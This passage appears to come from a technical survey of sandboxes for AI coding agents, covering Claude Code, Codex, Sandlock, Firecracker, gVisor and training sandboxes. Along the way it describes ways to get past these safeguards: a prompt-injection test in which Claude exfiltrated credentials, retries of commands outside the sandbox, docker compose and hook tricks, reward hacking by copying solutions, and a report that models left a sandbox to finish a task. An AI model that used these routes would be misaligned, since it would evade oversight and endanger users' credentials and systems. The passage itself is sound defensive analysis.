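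This advantage disappeared when the researchers overloaded the machine. With 256 attempts at once, preparation took 116 seconds with SWE-MiniSandbox and 124 with Docker, but whole attempts took 551 and 431 seconds, respectively. The limit on unpacking did not prevent this, because the attempts also competed for processor time. When the researchers spread the 256 attempts over two machines, whole attempts took 259 seconds with SWE-MiniSandbox. Its documentation recommends 128 sandboxes per machine.

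### How much of the saving is due to the method

Docker ran on a separate server with a different disk, and preparation time depends heavily on the disk, so part of the 65 seconds may come from the hardware. The network between the machines probably mattered less, since individual commands took 0.21 to 0.25 seconds with either method. Running both methods on one machine would show how much the hardware contributed. The second machine hardly helped Docker, which is unsurprising if the containers stayed on the single server described in the documentation.

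Containers can also take up less than 605 GB. The research organisation Epoch AI reduced its images for the same 500 tasks to 30 GiB, about a third of what SWE-MiniSandbox needs, by letting them share more of their contents. However, Epoch AI describes this as a sixfold reduction, which suggests its images originally took up about 180 GiB rather than 605 GB. It may have measured their size differently, for example in compressed form. SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide* describes a mode that keeps no images and needs about 120 GB during a run, but it is the slowest mode.

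Systems can also reduce preparation time while keeping containers. The system in *LEGO-RL* (2026) fetches parts of an image only when a program needs them. Sandbox setup took little of an attempt's time on average, although some sandboxes had long delays.

SWE-MiniSandbox also can't run every task. Yuan and colleagues kept only the SWE-smith tasks that worked with the default installation commands, about 20,000 of 50,000, but their storage comparison counts all 50,000. If the 13.5 GB covers only the tasks they kept, SWE-MiniSandbox uses about 0.7 MB per task, still far less than Docker's 5.9 MB. But the training results come only from tasks that were easy to install. A project that needs its own database or an unusual system library may still need a container, which Yuan and colleagues recommend for such tasks.

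### ProRL Agent's containers without administrator rights

SWE-MiniSandbox doesn't start a Docker container for each attempt, but it still needs extensive rights on the training machine. Its ready-made installation is a Docker image that users have to start with the `--privileged` option, which gives the container nearly all the powers of the host's administrator. Operators of shared clusters are unlikely to allow this.

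Nvidia's ProRL Agent keeps the containers but runs them under Slurm as an ordinary user's processes. It uses Singularity, Apptainer's predecessor, which, unlike Docker, doesn't need a permanent background service. Singularity's `--fakeroot` option lets an agent install packages as if it were the administrator, without giving it administrator rights on the host.

Singularity containers normally share the host's network, so two agents' test servers can try to use the same port, as Ana's two jobs did. ProRL Agent therefore gives each container its own loopback address, which programs on the same machine use to reach each other. Two servers can then both use port 8080, one at 127.0.0.2 and the other at 127.0.0.3.

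Separate addresses prevent port conflicts only if each program uses the address it receives. A server that listens on all of the machine's addresses still blocks its port for the others. Any program on the node's network can still connect to the servers. For stricter separation, ProRL Agent can turn off a container's network access.

Zhang and colleagues' system reduces waiting by having one group of workers start containers while others run agents and score finished attempts, but they give no figures for storage or container start-up time. They trained models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by the largest rose from 15.4% to 23.6%. This is evidence that training works in containers without administrator rights, but they did not compare the containers with another kind of sandbox.

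### Accidents, reproducibility and escape

Of the three purposes of isolation, SWE-MiniSandbox's results give the best evidence for preventing accidents. If the 128 agents had often overwritten each other's projects, the tests would have produced wrong scores, and the trained models should have done worse than those trained with Docker. Some accidents are still possible. SWE-MiniSandbox does not use the control groups that Docker sets up, so one agent's program can take memory that the others need. Its installation guide calls for mount namespaces but not PID namespaces. Without PID namespaces, an agent that tries to stop its own Python programs may also stop those of other attempts.

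The evidence on reproducibility is mixed. Each attempt starts from stored archives, and SWE-MiniSandbox normally accepts an environment only if a known correct solution passes the task's tests in it. But the sandboxes use the host's system programs, and package versions can differ from those in the official images. In one example, the testing program pytest was version 8.3.4 in Docker and 9.0.2 in SWE-MiniSandbox.

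Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by scoring the same solutions with both methods. SWE-MiniSandbox accepted 18 solutions that the official containers rejected, 7 from SWE-Agent-7B and 11 from a larger model. It never rejected a solution that the containers accepted. The researchers trace all 18 differences to known problems with the environments or the network, which had led them to skip some tests and count nine whole tasks as passed. Errors of this size may be acceptable in training, but they would inflate a published score by one or two percentage points.

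Yuan and colleagues claim "strong isolation" for SWE-MiniSandbox, but they report no test in which a program tried to leave its directory, even though chroot does not reliably hold a program with administrator rights. They directly compare only the output of the file editor, Python and pytest in the two kinds of sandbox. In their section on limitations, they call the boundary lighter than that of a full container or virtual machine, and less suitable for untrusted or malicious code. They also exclude tasks that change the kernel, and note that SWE-MiniSandbox offers less control over the network than Docker.

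Escape matters more in reinforcement learning than in an ordinary build, because training rewards whatever makes the tests pass. An agent that copies the correct solution from the project's history gets the same score as one that finds the bug itself. To prevent this, the system described in *LEGO-RL* hides the history while the agent works and uses a separate process, which the agent cannot change, to control the agent's network access. An agent that got out of its SWE-MiniSandbox directory could also copy from the other seven attempts at its task, which are on the same disk when training runs on one machine.

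## Restricting an agent's commands on a developer's own machine

In training, each agent works on its own copy of a project, but a developer usually wants an agent to change the real project, in the folder where she edits and runs it. Without a sandbox, the agent's commands can open any file she can, including those in her other projects.

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, each come with a sandbox that runs the agent's commands directly on the developer's system but limits which files and network addresses those commands can reach. Neither sandbox needs a container image or a second kernel.

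### Anthropic's figures on permission prompts

Claude Code originally relied on its users to stop harmful actions. It could read files freely but asked for permission before changing a file, using the network or running all but a few harmless commands. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one the more they saw. With the sandbox, commands that stay within set limits can run without a prompt. This cut prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, according to its *Beyond permission prompts* (2025).

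Both figures come from Anthropic, and neither measures how many attacks were stopped. Careful users would also approve 93% of prompts if 93% of the commands were harmless. To show that people overlook dangerous commands, Anthropic would have to report how many of the approved commands did damage. The 84% reduction in prompts measures convenience, and removing all the prompts without adding a sandbox would have reduced them by 100%.

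### One command on Linux

Suppose Ana has opened Claude Code in ~/shop, the folder of a web shop she is writing. The agent is about to run `npm install`, which downloads the JavaScript packages the project needs and can run scripts that their authors included. Ana has turned on the sandbox, which is off by default, and has chosen the mode in which most sandboxed commands run without her approval.

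Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. It checks the command against Ana's permission rules, then starts it through bubblewrap, the program CSCS also uses to put agents in new namespaces. Every process the command starts, including the packages' scripts, has the same limits.

The command can read almost the whole computer. This includes Ana's SSH keys and cloud passwords, because Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block. Commands also inherit Claude Code's environment variables, including any passwords stored there, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Ana can block access to individual files or to most of her home directory. She can also set Claude Code to give commands a placeholder instead of a password. The proxy described below then replaces the placeholder with the real password in requests to approved servers.

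A test at Anthropic in February 2026 shows the risk of leaving credentials readable. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a ready-made prompt whose setup steps included reading the employee's cloud credentials and sending them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so the model had little reason to find it suspicious, and Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network access would have stopped this. Under the sandbox's default rules, a command could still have read the credentials, so preventing the theft would have depended entirely on the network limits.

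Writing is much more restricted. The command can change files only in ~/shop, any folders Ana has added and the temporary directory that TMPDIR points to. All of Ana's sessions share this temporary directory, so they can still overwrite each other's temporary files. Slurm prevents this by giving each job a private /tmp. Commands outside the sandbox use a different temporary directory, so they may not find temporary files that a sandboxed command created. If npm needs to write to its package cache in Ana's home directory, she has to add the cache to the list of writable folders, and the sandboxed commands then share it with her own.

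The command runs in a network namespace with no outside connection. It can reach the internet only through a UNIX socket connected to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards permitted connections. Claude Code sets environment variables that tell npm, curl and similar programs to use the proxy. When npm requests registry.npmjs.org, the proxy checks the name against a list of allowed hosts. The list starts empty, so Claude Code asks Ana whether to allow the host, and she can agree for this session or permanently. If the proxy refuses the connection, npm gets an error, and Claude Code names the blocked host in the result returned to the model.

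The proxy normally checks only the hostname the program gives, not the contents of the encrypted connection. If Ana allows github.com, a malicious script may be able to upload her files to somebody else's account there. The script may also be able to reach a different server by giving an allowed hostname, a technique called domain fronting.

Programs that ignore the proxy variables, such as most database drivers, cannot connect even to allowed hosts. Each command also has its own local network, so test servers started by different commands can use the same port. However, a sandboxed command cannot directly reach a server that Ana started in her own terminal.

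Claude Code needs a seccomp filter to block UNIX sockets that have a file path, because the network namespace leaves them open. The filter is an optional part of the installation. The socket of Docker's background service is especially dangerous, because a command that can use it has, in effect, access to the whole host.

### The same command on macOS

macOS has no Linux namespaces, so Claude Code uses Seatbelt, a sandboxing framework built into the system. A Seatbelt profile lists what a process may do, and the kernel refuses everything else. The command sees the ordinary files and network of the machine, but by default it can connect only to the proxy.

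Ana can let commands on a Mac connect to servers on the same machine, but this gives them access to every local port. A command could then act outside the sandbox through, for example, a debugger that doesn't ask for a password. Seatbelt also blocks Apple Events, the messages that Mac programs use to control each other. If Ana allows them, a command can start other programs without a sandbox.

### When the sandbox refuses a command

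Suppose one of the packages' scripts tries to add a line to ~/.bashrc, a file of commands that run whenever Ana opens a terminal. On Linux the script fails with the error "Read-only file system". The model receives the error and may try to rerun the command without the sandbox. Normally Ana then gets a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)". If she approves, all of `npm install` runs with her full permissions, including everything else the script does.

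The sandbox removes many harmless prompts, but a prompt to run a command outside the sandbox can undo all of its limits, and Ana may approve it out of habit. Anthropic acknowledges that hostile instructions or a tired user can get Claude Code to run a command unsandboxed. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent in a virtual machine, had no process outside the virtual machine that could make such exceptions.

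Claude Code doesn't always ask the user before retrying a command outside the sandbox. If Ana has an allow rule for `npm install`, the rule also approves running it without the sandbox. In auto mode, a second model judges the request instead of the user. According to Anthropic, that model catches about 83% of actions that overstep the agent's task and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. A stricter setting turns off retries outside the sandbox.

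Ana can also list commands that always run outside the sandbox. She needs this for Docker, which doesn't work inside it. However, `docker compose` takes its instructions from a file in the project, so the agent can edit that file and have Docker carry out the new instructions with Ana's full access.

### What runs outside Claude Code's sandbox

The sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's own tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow its permission rules instead. If Ana uses the sandbox settings to hide ~/.ssh from commands, those settings don't restrict the agent's file reader. A permission rule against reading the folder applies to both the commands and the file reader.

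MCP servers on the user's machine and hooks also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. MCP servers are helper programs that give an agent additional tools, for example to search a database. Hooks are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points, such as after every edit.

Anthropic therefore considers the command sandbox insufficient for unattended agents. It recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or its separate "sandbox runtime", which applies bubblewrap or Seatbelt to the agent and its helpers together.

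The sandbox cannot start if bubblewrap is missing or the system is unsupported. Windows is unsupported unless Claude Code runs inside WSL2, the Linux environment built into Windows. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default security policy stops bubblewrap from creating the user namespaces it needs until an administrator adds an exception.

If the sandbox is unavailable, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. The failIfUnavailable setting makes Claude Code exit instead. I think this would be the better default, because a user who has turned the sandbox on probably expects commands to run inside it. To check that the sandbox works, Anthropic suggests asking the agent to create a file in the home directory, which should fail.

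### How Codex differs

Codex's sandbox is on by default and covers its built-in file operations as well as its commands, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. For folders under version control, Codex recommends letting the agent edit files and run commands in the workspace. For other folders, it recommends read-only access, since the user could not easily undo the agent's changes.

The table compares the two agents' defaults, based on Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 and OpenAI's from June 2026.

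| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | off | on |
| Linux | bubblewrap, optional seccomp filter | bubblewrap and seccomp |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Windows | only inside WSL2 | its own sandbox, or the Linux one inside WSL2 |
| Writable folders | working directory and a temporary directory for each user | working directory and shared ones such as /tmp |
| Project's .git folder | hooks and settings are read-only | entirely read-only |
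| Commands' network access | asks about each new host | off |
| Built-in file tools | outside the sandbox | inside |

Codex formerly used Landlock and seccomp on Linux (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*) but has since moved to bubblewrap. If bubblewrap is missing, Codex shows a warning at startup and tries a bundled helper, which also needs user namespaces. For Windows, OpenAI built its own sandbox because it found no suitable one in the operating system.

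Because /tmp is part of Codex's workspace, Ana's two builds would presumably conflict there again. Codex also keeps the .git folder read-only, so an agent has to leave the sandbox to run `git commit`, while Claude Code allows commits inside its sandbox.

If a user turns on network access in Codex, commands can connect to any server. To restrict them to certain hosts, the user must also enable a proxy, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Claude Code's list of hosts is easier to expand gradually, but it requires more decisions from the user.

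A Codex command can run outside the sandbox if the user approves it or has already allowed commands that start the same way. The user can also let a reviewer agent make these decisions. It checks for data theft and destructive actions, among other things. If the reviewer fails or takes too long, the command does not run. OpenAI uses this reviewer in its own work, along with a list of expected hosts, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex can also run in the sandbox without prompts, or in a "full access" mode with neither sandbox nor prompts.

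### Files that outlive the sandbox

Suppose a malicious package adds lines to the tests in ~/shop that copy Ana's SSH keys to a server. When the agent runs the tests in the sandbox, the proxy blocks the connection. When Ana later runs them in her own terminal, the same lines send her keys to the server. The attack works because Ana runs a file from the shared workspace with her full permissions, so no program has to break out of the sandbox.

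Both agents protect some files in the workspace for this reason. Claude Code stops sandboxed commands from changing its own settings, the settings of common code editors, or Git's hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at moments such as before a commit. Without this protection, a command could write a hook that would run at Ana's next commit. Claude Code also blocks files that would make Git treat the project folder itself as a repository's internal data, which can include settings that make Git run programs.

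No such list can protect all of the project's code, because the agent's job is to change it. Ana can look at the changes in Git before she runs anything, but in most JavaScript projects Git ignores the folder of downloaded packages, so changes there don't show up. Running the tests in a sandbox would be safer, but she still has to review the code because she will eventually have to run the shop with real passwords and a real database.

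On Linux, the sandbox runtime makes its list of protected files only once, at launch, so it doesn't protect the hooks of a repository that the agent downloads later. It also leaves some of Claude Code's configuration writable unless the user blocks it. An agent could use that configuration to install a hook that runs without a sandbox the next time Ana starts Claude Code. Anthropic advises users to review the writable folders after unattended runs.

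Shared configuration can also carry an attack from a repository to the user. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a repository included a settings file that defined a hook, and Claude Code ran the hook at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the answer before processing such files.

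Text can persist in the same way. Claude Code loads notes for the agent from files called CLAUDE.md, so it reloads any hostile instructions in them in every new session.

### Sandlock

An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, and starting a container for each takes noticeable time. In May 2026, Cong Wang of Multikernel Technologies and Yusheng Zheng of the University of California, Santa Cruz published *Sandlock*, which describes an alternative, a Linux sandbox that does not require administrator rights, container images or namespaces. It can therefore avoid the user namespaces that stop bubblewrap from working on some Ubuntu systems.

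Sandlock divides its rules by when it can decide them. Some are fixed before a command starts, such as which folders the command may read or write, which network ports it may use and which system calls it may never make. Sandlock gives these rules to the kernel through Landlock and a seccomp filter, and the kernel enforces them without further involvement from Sandlock.

Other decisions depend on what the command does as it runs. For example, a seccomp filter cannot see which server a program is trying to reach. Sandlock instead has the kernel pause such calls and notify a supervisor, a small process outside the sandbox. A connection then works as follows:

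1. The program asks the kernel to connect to an address stored in its memory.
2. The kernel pauses the call and notifies the supervisor.
3. The supervisor copies the address and checks the copy against the list of allowed servers.
4. If the server is allowed, the supervisor makes the connection itself, using the program's socket and its own copy of the address.

The copy matters because another thread of the program could change the original address after the check. If the supervisor let the paused call continue, the kernel would read the address again and might connect to a different server.

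The supervisor can also tighten the rules while a command runs. Installing packages requires the network, but testing them usually does not, so the agent's software can withdraw network access when the test program starts. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on program names to block anything, since an attacker can rename a program. The supervisor can capture a command's file changes so the user can discard them later.

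Sandlock can also divide a task into stages with different permissions, connected by pipes that pass each stage's output to the next. One stage might read private files without network access, while another uses the network but cannot open those files. This limits what hostile instructions can do in either stage. However, Sandlock doesn't check what passes through the pipes, so the first stage can still send private data to the second.

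On a workstation with a 6-core processor, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, for a total of about 6. Docker took roughly 44 times as long, but it is a less useful comparison for Claude Code and Codex, which do not start a container for each command. Wang and Zheng list about 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap and a similar tool, but they did not benchmark either tool. If that figure is right, Sandlock would save an agent about 2.4 seconds over 100 commands, which is small compared with the time the model takes to choose them.

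Sandlock slowed programs very little when the kernel alone enforced the rules. The database Redis handled 75,200 write requests per second in Sandlock and 75,500 without a sandbox, a difference within the measurement noise. Checks by the supervisor added more delay, raising the time to send a small message and receive a reply from 20 to 55 microseconds. That increase would still be negligible for a call to a language model.

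Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of whether Sandlock allowed and blocked what it should, and it passed all ten. The checks show that the basic rules work, but they don't test whether Sandlock can stop someone who is trying to escape. The developers ran all the measurements themselves and call the evaluation preliminary.

Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later with Landlock and does not start without the features it needs, so it would not run at CSCS, which has not enabled Landlock. Compilers need access to a temporary directory, which two builds would share unless Sandlock captured their changes separately.

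Wang and Zheng assume that the host's kernel has no exploitable flaws. For hostile programs from many different customers, they recommend a microVM instead.

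## A separate kernel for each agent: microVMs and gVisor

When a company runs agents on its own servers, unvetted programs from many customers share each machine. If they also share a kernel, one customer could use a flaw in it to read the others' files. To prevent this, cloud providers use Firecracker and gVisor, which give each sandbox its own kernel.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) wrote Firecracker for Lambda, its service for running customers' short programs. Lambda originally gave each customer a virtual machine and separated that customer's programs with containers. The paper *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) explains that AWS wanted to run thousands of programs from different customers on one server. With containers, it would have had to either allow risky system calls or block calls that some programs need. Ordinary virtual machines typically take seconds to start,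 and their memory overhead is large for programs that may need only 128 MB.

### How Firecracker starts a microVM

The Linux kernel includes a hypervisor, KVM, which uses the processor's virtualization features to run guests. KVM relies on an ordinary process, called a virtual machine monitor, to simulate each guest's disks and network cards. QEMU, a popular monitor, has more than 1.4 million lines of code and can simulate over 40 devices. Firecracker, another monitor, has about 50,000 lines and simulates only a few devices. AWS wrote it in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors.

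A microVM starts in five steps:

1. A small program called the jailer prepares a restricted environment on the host. It uses chroot, new PID and network namespaces, an account without special privileges and a strict seccomp filter.
2. The jailer starts Firecracker in this environment. Every microVM has its own Firecracker process, which can see little besides its own program file and the guest's disk image.
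3. The cloud service sends Firecracker the settings through a UNIX socket, including the amount of memory, the number of processors, the guest kernel and at least one disk.
4. Firecracker sets up the virtual machine through KVM and loads the guest kernel directly into its memory. It skips the BIOS, the start-up program of an ordinary PC.
5. The guest kernel starts, finds its few devices and launches the customer's program.

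The guest has a disk, a network card, a serial port and a basic keyboard controller. When the customer's program saves a file, the guest kernel decides which blocks of the disk to change. Firecracker writes those blocks to the disk image, a single large file on the host, so the host's kernel never has to interpret the guest's folders and file names. AWS chose not to let guests open folders on the host because file-system code is large and complex, and Agache and colleagues did not want guests to reach it.

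The jailer uses some of the same Linux features as the agents' sandboxes in earlier sections, but it confines Firecracker itself. This second barrier matters only if the customer's program, which already runs inside the virtual machine, takes over Firecracker.

### How gVisor answers a system call

gVisor runs ordinary container images and does not simulate a computer. Its kernel is the Sentry, a process written in Go, another language that prevents many memory errors. In late 2019, the Sentry supported 237 of Linux's roughly 350 system calls, according to Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020), in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*. A program that needs one of the others may not work in gVisor.

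Suppose a program in gVisor reads a settings file:

1. The program makes a system call. A seccomp filter intercepts it, and the host's kernel passes control to the Sentry instead of carrying out the call.
2. The Sentry looks up the file in its own tables and checks the program's permissions.
3. If the file is on the host, the Sentry asks the Gofer, a separate process that handles files for the sandbox.
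4. The Sentry copies the contents into the program's memory and lets the program continue.

This way of intercepting calls has been the default since 2023, according to shayon.dev. gVisor can also intercept them with KVM.

The Sentry can handle many calls with little help from the host. For example, it requests memory from the host in 16 MB blocks and divides these among its programs. A program that allocates 1 GB in thousands of small pieces causes only 64 requests to the host's kernel. The Sentry also has its own network code, which tracks connections and assembles packets.

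The Sentry separates a sandbox from the host but does not separate the programs within that sandbox from each other. If a company runs several customers' jobs in one gVisor container, the jobs share a Sentry, and the company again needs namespaces to keep them apart.

### What an attacker has to break

An attacker in an ordinary container may need only one flaw in the host's kernel to escape. In gVisor, the attacker first has to take over the Sentry, which has had security flaws. The Sentry cannot open host files itself and is allowed to make only 53 kinds of system call, or 68 if it uses the host's network code. The attacker therefore also needs a flaw in one of those calls or in the Gofer.

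Firecracker's design assumes that the attacker already controls the guest's kernel. An attacker who goes through the simulated devices needs one flaw to take over the Firecracker process and a second to get out of the jail. But KVM is part of the host's kernel, and the guest interacts with it directly. A single flaw in KVM, if serious enough, could therefore give the attacker the whole host, as could a flaw in the processor.

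In *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine*, Huici estimates that about 250,000 lines of code have to be free of such flaws for a virtual machine, and 40 million for a container. Huici runs Unikraft, which sells microVM technology. The comparison exaggerates the difference. The 40 million lines are the entire Linux source, including drivers that a given server never loads. The 250,000 lines cover only the hypervisor, although Firecracker also depends on the host's ordinary code for disks, networks and scheduling.

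Huici also lists nine flaws from 2024 and 2025 that let programs escape from containers, and reports that attackers were using at least one by mid-2026. This is stronger evidence, but only one of the nine flaws was in the Linux kernel. The other eight were in container software such as runc, so counting lines of kernel code misses much of the risk.

Anjali and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin measured how much of the host's kernel each method uses. They ran tests of the processor, network, memory and files for ten minutes each and recorded which of the kernel's 806,318 lines of code ran at least once. The table shows the results, along with the system calls each method allows and the round-trip time of a small network message.

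| | Ordinary process | Container | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed system calls to the host | all, about 350 | all except 44 | 53 | 36 |
| Lines of host kernel code run | 63,163 | 90,595 | 91,161 | 77,392 |
| Network round trip (microseconds) | 146 | 149 | 319 | 371 |

gVisor ran slightly more of the host's kernel than a container did, even though it has a kernel of its own. Its network packets, for example, still pass through much of the host's network code. But this doesn't make gVisor as easy to attack as a container. The tests were harmless programs, whereas an attacker looks for unusual calls with unusual arguments. A program in a container can make such calls to the host itself, while in gVisor the Sentry decides what to ask the host. The researchers themselves say that line counts give only a hint about security.

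The attacker may also be the agent itself, since Anthropic has seen its models leave a sandbox to complete a task.

### Start-up time and spare machines

AWS, its developer, reports that Firecracker starts a customer's program in less than 125 milliseconds and that one host can create up to 150 microVMs per second. These figures are from before 2020 and are for a small guest kernel. In the same tests, a network card added about 20 milliseconds to the start time, and Ubuntu's standard kernel added about 900.

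Huici cites a start-up time of about 4 milliseconds for a 2017 prototype virtual machine, compared with 150 milliseconds for a Docker container. But that virtual machine was minimal, and a coding agent usually needs a full set of Linux programs.

Wang and Zheng object that containers and microVMs add disproportionate overhead to the scripts agents often run, which last only about 50 milliseconds. Waiting 125 milliseconds for a microVM to start before each script would more than triple the total time. An agent that works in the same microVM for an hour waits only once.

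Lambda avoids the wait by keeping a few microVMs running in reserve. The average number it needs is

$$N = r \times t$$

where r is the number of new machines per second and t is the time to prepare one. At eight machines per second and 0.125 seconds each, N is 1, so a single spare machine is enough on average. If preparing a machine also includes ten seconds of installing a project's packages, N rises to about 80. For coding agents, the files and packages therefore often matter more than the time the kernel takes to start.

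### Slower networks and files

Anjali and colleagues found almost no difference in speed for programs that mainly calculate, because such programs rarely need the kernel. But on a network link of 10 gigabits per second, gVisor transferred only 0.8 gigabits per second with its own network code and 3 with the host's. Firecracker was as fast as an ordinary process. gVisor was also much slower when a program requested memory in many small pieces.

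All the methods read files at similar speeds when the data was not yet in memory. Firecracker appeared to write files fastest only because it did not ensure that the data reached the disk. In AWS's own tests, a Firecracker guest managed about 13,000 small random reads per second on a disk that could handle over 340,000, because Firecracker processed them one at a time. Agache and colleagues expected to fix both problems. Since gVisor's default method of intercepting system calls has also changed, these results from 2020 are a poor guide to today's speeds.

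More recently, *Caging the Agents* (2026) estimated that, for a healthcare company's agents, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection and slowed sequential file reads by about 20 to 40%. This hardly affected the agents because they spent most of their time waiting for the language model, which took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds per answer. gVisor would delay a coding agent more when it compiles a large program, because it opens thousands of files between two answers. Wang and Zheng also warn that some build tools depend on details of system calls that gVisor may handle differently.

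### Memory that guests keep

Agache and colleagues measured a memory overhead of about 3 MB for each Firecracker microVM, compared with 131 MB for QEMU. The 3 MB covers only the Firecracker process. It excludes the guest's kernel, which uses part of the memory the customer has chosen for the microVM, so the figure does not show how many agents fit on a server.

One reason for the difference is that every kernel keeps recently read files in memory. Programs in ordinary containers on one host can use the same cached copy of a file, but each virtual machine has its own kernel and therefore its own cache. If 100 virtual machines read the same 500 MB of Python packages, their caches could take up 50 GB, and the host may keep another copy of the data. However, in Anjali and colleagues' tests, reading from the virtual machine's own cache was nearly twice as fast as reading from the host's.

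The host can save memory by finding identical pages in different guests and keeping only one copy. AWS turns this off for Lambda, because a program can time its reads of a shared page to learn whether another customer's program has just used it. This is an unintended channel, like Ana's disk. DeepSeek does share memory between sandboxes, according to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*. The risk is probably smaller there, because all the sandboxes run jobs for the same company.

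One DeepSeek server can hold up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. The extra kernels may account for only part of this fourfold difference. DeepSeek uses containers mainly for software engineering and microVMs for tasks such as security research or operating a desktop, which may need more memory anyway.

Agents also leave much of a microVM's memory unused. The sandbox is nearly idle while the agent waits for the model, but memory use rises sharply when the agent runs a program such as a compiler. When the program finishes, the guest's kernel marks the memory as free, but the host often keeps it reserved for that guest. The host can reduce the guest's memory, but the next command may then run out.

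Wu, Liao and Gu (2026), in *Tide*, solve this by having the guest signal to the host which memory it no longer needs. They changed the guest's kernel and Firecracker so that each command gets its own region of memory, which the host takes back when the command ends. During long waits for the model, the host can also move the agent program's own memory to disk. In replays of six tasks with three coding agents, this reduced memory use over time by 34 to 45% and made the agents 1 to 5% slower. The memory figures exclude what was already in use when each replay began, so the percentage reduction for a whole server would be smaller.

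The problem is most serious on small servers. *TenonAgent* (2026) reports that in tests of Firecracker on hosts with 8, 12 and 16 GB of memory, only 20 to 70% of attempts succeeded when there was no way to take memory back from waiting agents. All attempts succeeded with TenonAgent, which gives that memory to agents that are running commands. Both sets of measurements come from the systems' own developers.

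### Getting files in and out

Ana could avoid her conflict over /tmp by running each build in its own microVM, but neither build could then access her project. She would have to provide it through a disk image, the network or a file share.

A disk image contains a copy of the project as it was when Ana made the image. Many guests can share a read-only image, but two guests writing to the same ordinary image can damage its file system, because each kernel operates as if nothing else is changing the disk. Ana would therefore give each build its own writable image and copy the results back when it finishes.

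The guests could also download the project from a repository, fetch packages from a server and upload their results. This suits agents that already work with Git, but every server they can reach may become shared state.

A file share lets guests work directly on the same folder, and some desktop agents use one. Firecracker does not offer file shares because AWS removed the code for them. gVisor can share host files between containers through the Gofer, or it can keep all of a sandbox's changes in memory, leaving the host's files unchanged.

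### Clones of one snapshot

Linux can copy a running process quickly with the `fork` system call. The two processes share memory until one of them changes it. *Aquifer* (2026) explains that a microVM cannot be copied this way, because each one needs its own virtual processors, disk, network card and records in the host's kernel.

Cloud providers use snapshots instead. They start one microVM, install the packages and save its memory, processor registers and device state. They can restore this snapshot many times, and shayon.dev reports that each copy starts in milliseconds.

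Containers can use snapshots too. *Readie* (2026) describes a system that saves the memory of a container with common libraries already loaded, so scripts do not have to load them again. The paper warns that letting different requests share live memory can weaken the isolation between them.

A snapshot also copies values that are supposed to be unique. If a provider takes a snapshot of an agent's microVM after a program has seeded its random number generator, two clones may generate the same "random" session numbers, passwords or encryption keys. They may also choose the same name for a results file. This does no harm on their separate disks, but if both upload the file to the same storage folder, the second will overwrite the first, even though each agent has its own kernel.

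A hypervisor can notify a Linux guest that it is a clone, and the kernel will then reseed its own random number generator. But the kernel can't replace values that programs have already stored in memory, so it is safer to take the snapshot before any program creates keys or identifiers and let each clone create its own.

Reusing a microVM causes a related problem. Lambda runs a customer's program many times in the same microVM, so a program that adds 1 to a counter in memory returns a higher number each time. Reuse lets a program keep a database connection open, but it doesn't suit an agent that needs a fresh start.

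### Kubernetes Agent Sandbox

Kubernetes is widely used software for running containers on many machines. One of its developer groups maintains Agent Sandbox, which lets a company request a sandbox for an agent with a short file. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, gives an example, shortened here:

```
apiVersion: agents.x-k8s.io/v1alpha1
kind: Sandbox
metadata:
  name: session-17
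spec:
  podTemplate:
    spec:
      runtimeClassName: gvisor
      automountServiceAccountToken: false
```

The runtimeClassName line selects gVisor. A different name there selects Kata Containers, which runs each pod (a group of containers that belong together) in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The company can therefore change the kind of isolation without rewriting the agent. The last line keeps Kubernetes from giving the sandbox an access token that the agent might use to control other parts of the system.

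Agent Sandbox can keep a sandbox's identity and state during a long task and prepare sandboxes in advance to reduce waiting. Podala Narasimha recommends deleting each sandbox after its session, because text left by one user could influence the next user's agent. The paper reports no measurements of speed or of how well the sandboxes resist attacks.

According to Wu and colleagues, other services use microVMs by default, including Amazon's AgentCore and E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents.

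### Claude.ai's temporary containers

In claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Each session gets its own temporary file system. Anthropic chose this design to protect its servers and to separate its customers from each other.

Before the launch, Anthropic spent most of its security review on the parts it had built itself, such as the connections between its services. It trusted gVisor more because strong attackers had been testing it for years. Anthropic reports that gVisor and the hypervisors in its products have since been dependable, while a network proxy it had built itself failed. The company's account suggests that a stronger kernel boundary would not have prevented that failure.

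The design also prevents Claude from opening files on the user's computer and gives it no permanent workspace in which to continue a project later.

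## A desktop agent in a virtual machine that shares the user's folders

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. Unlike claude.ai, it can use files on the user's computer, for example to sort a folder of invoices. It works in folders the user connects to it, and it originally ran in a virtual machine on the same computer.

Claude Code's sandbox relies on its users, who are mostly programmers, to approve exceptions. Anthropic did not want Cowork to rely on office workers in the same way, because few of them could judge a command such as `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file whose name ends in ".tmp" from the current folder and its subfolders. Cowork therefore needed a boundary that always applied and required no decisions from the user.

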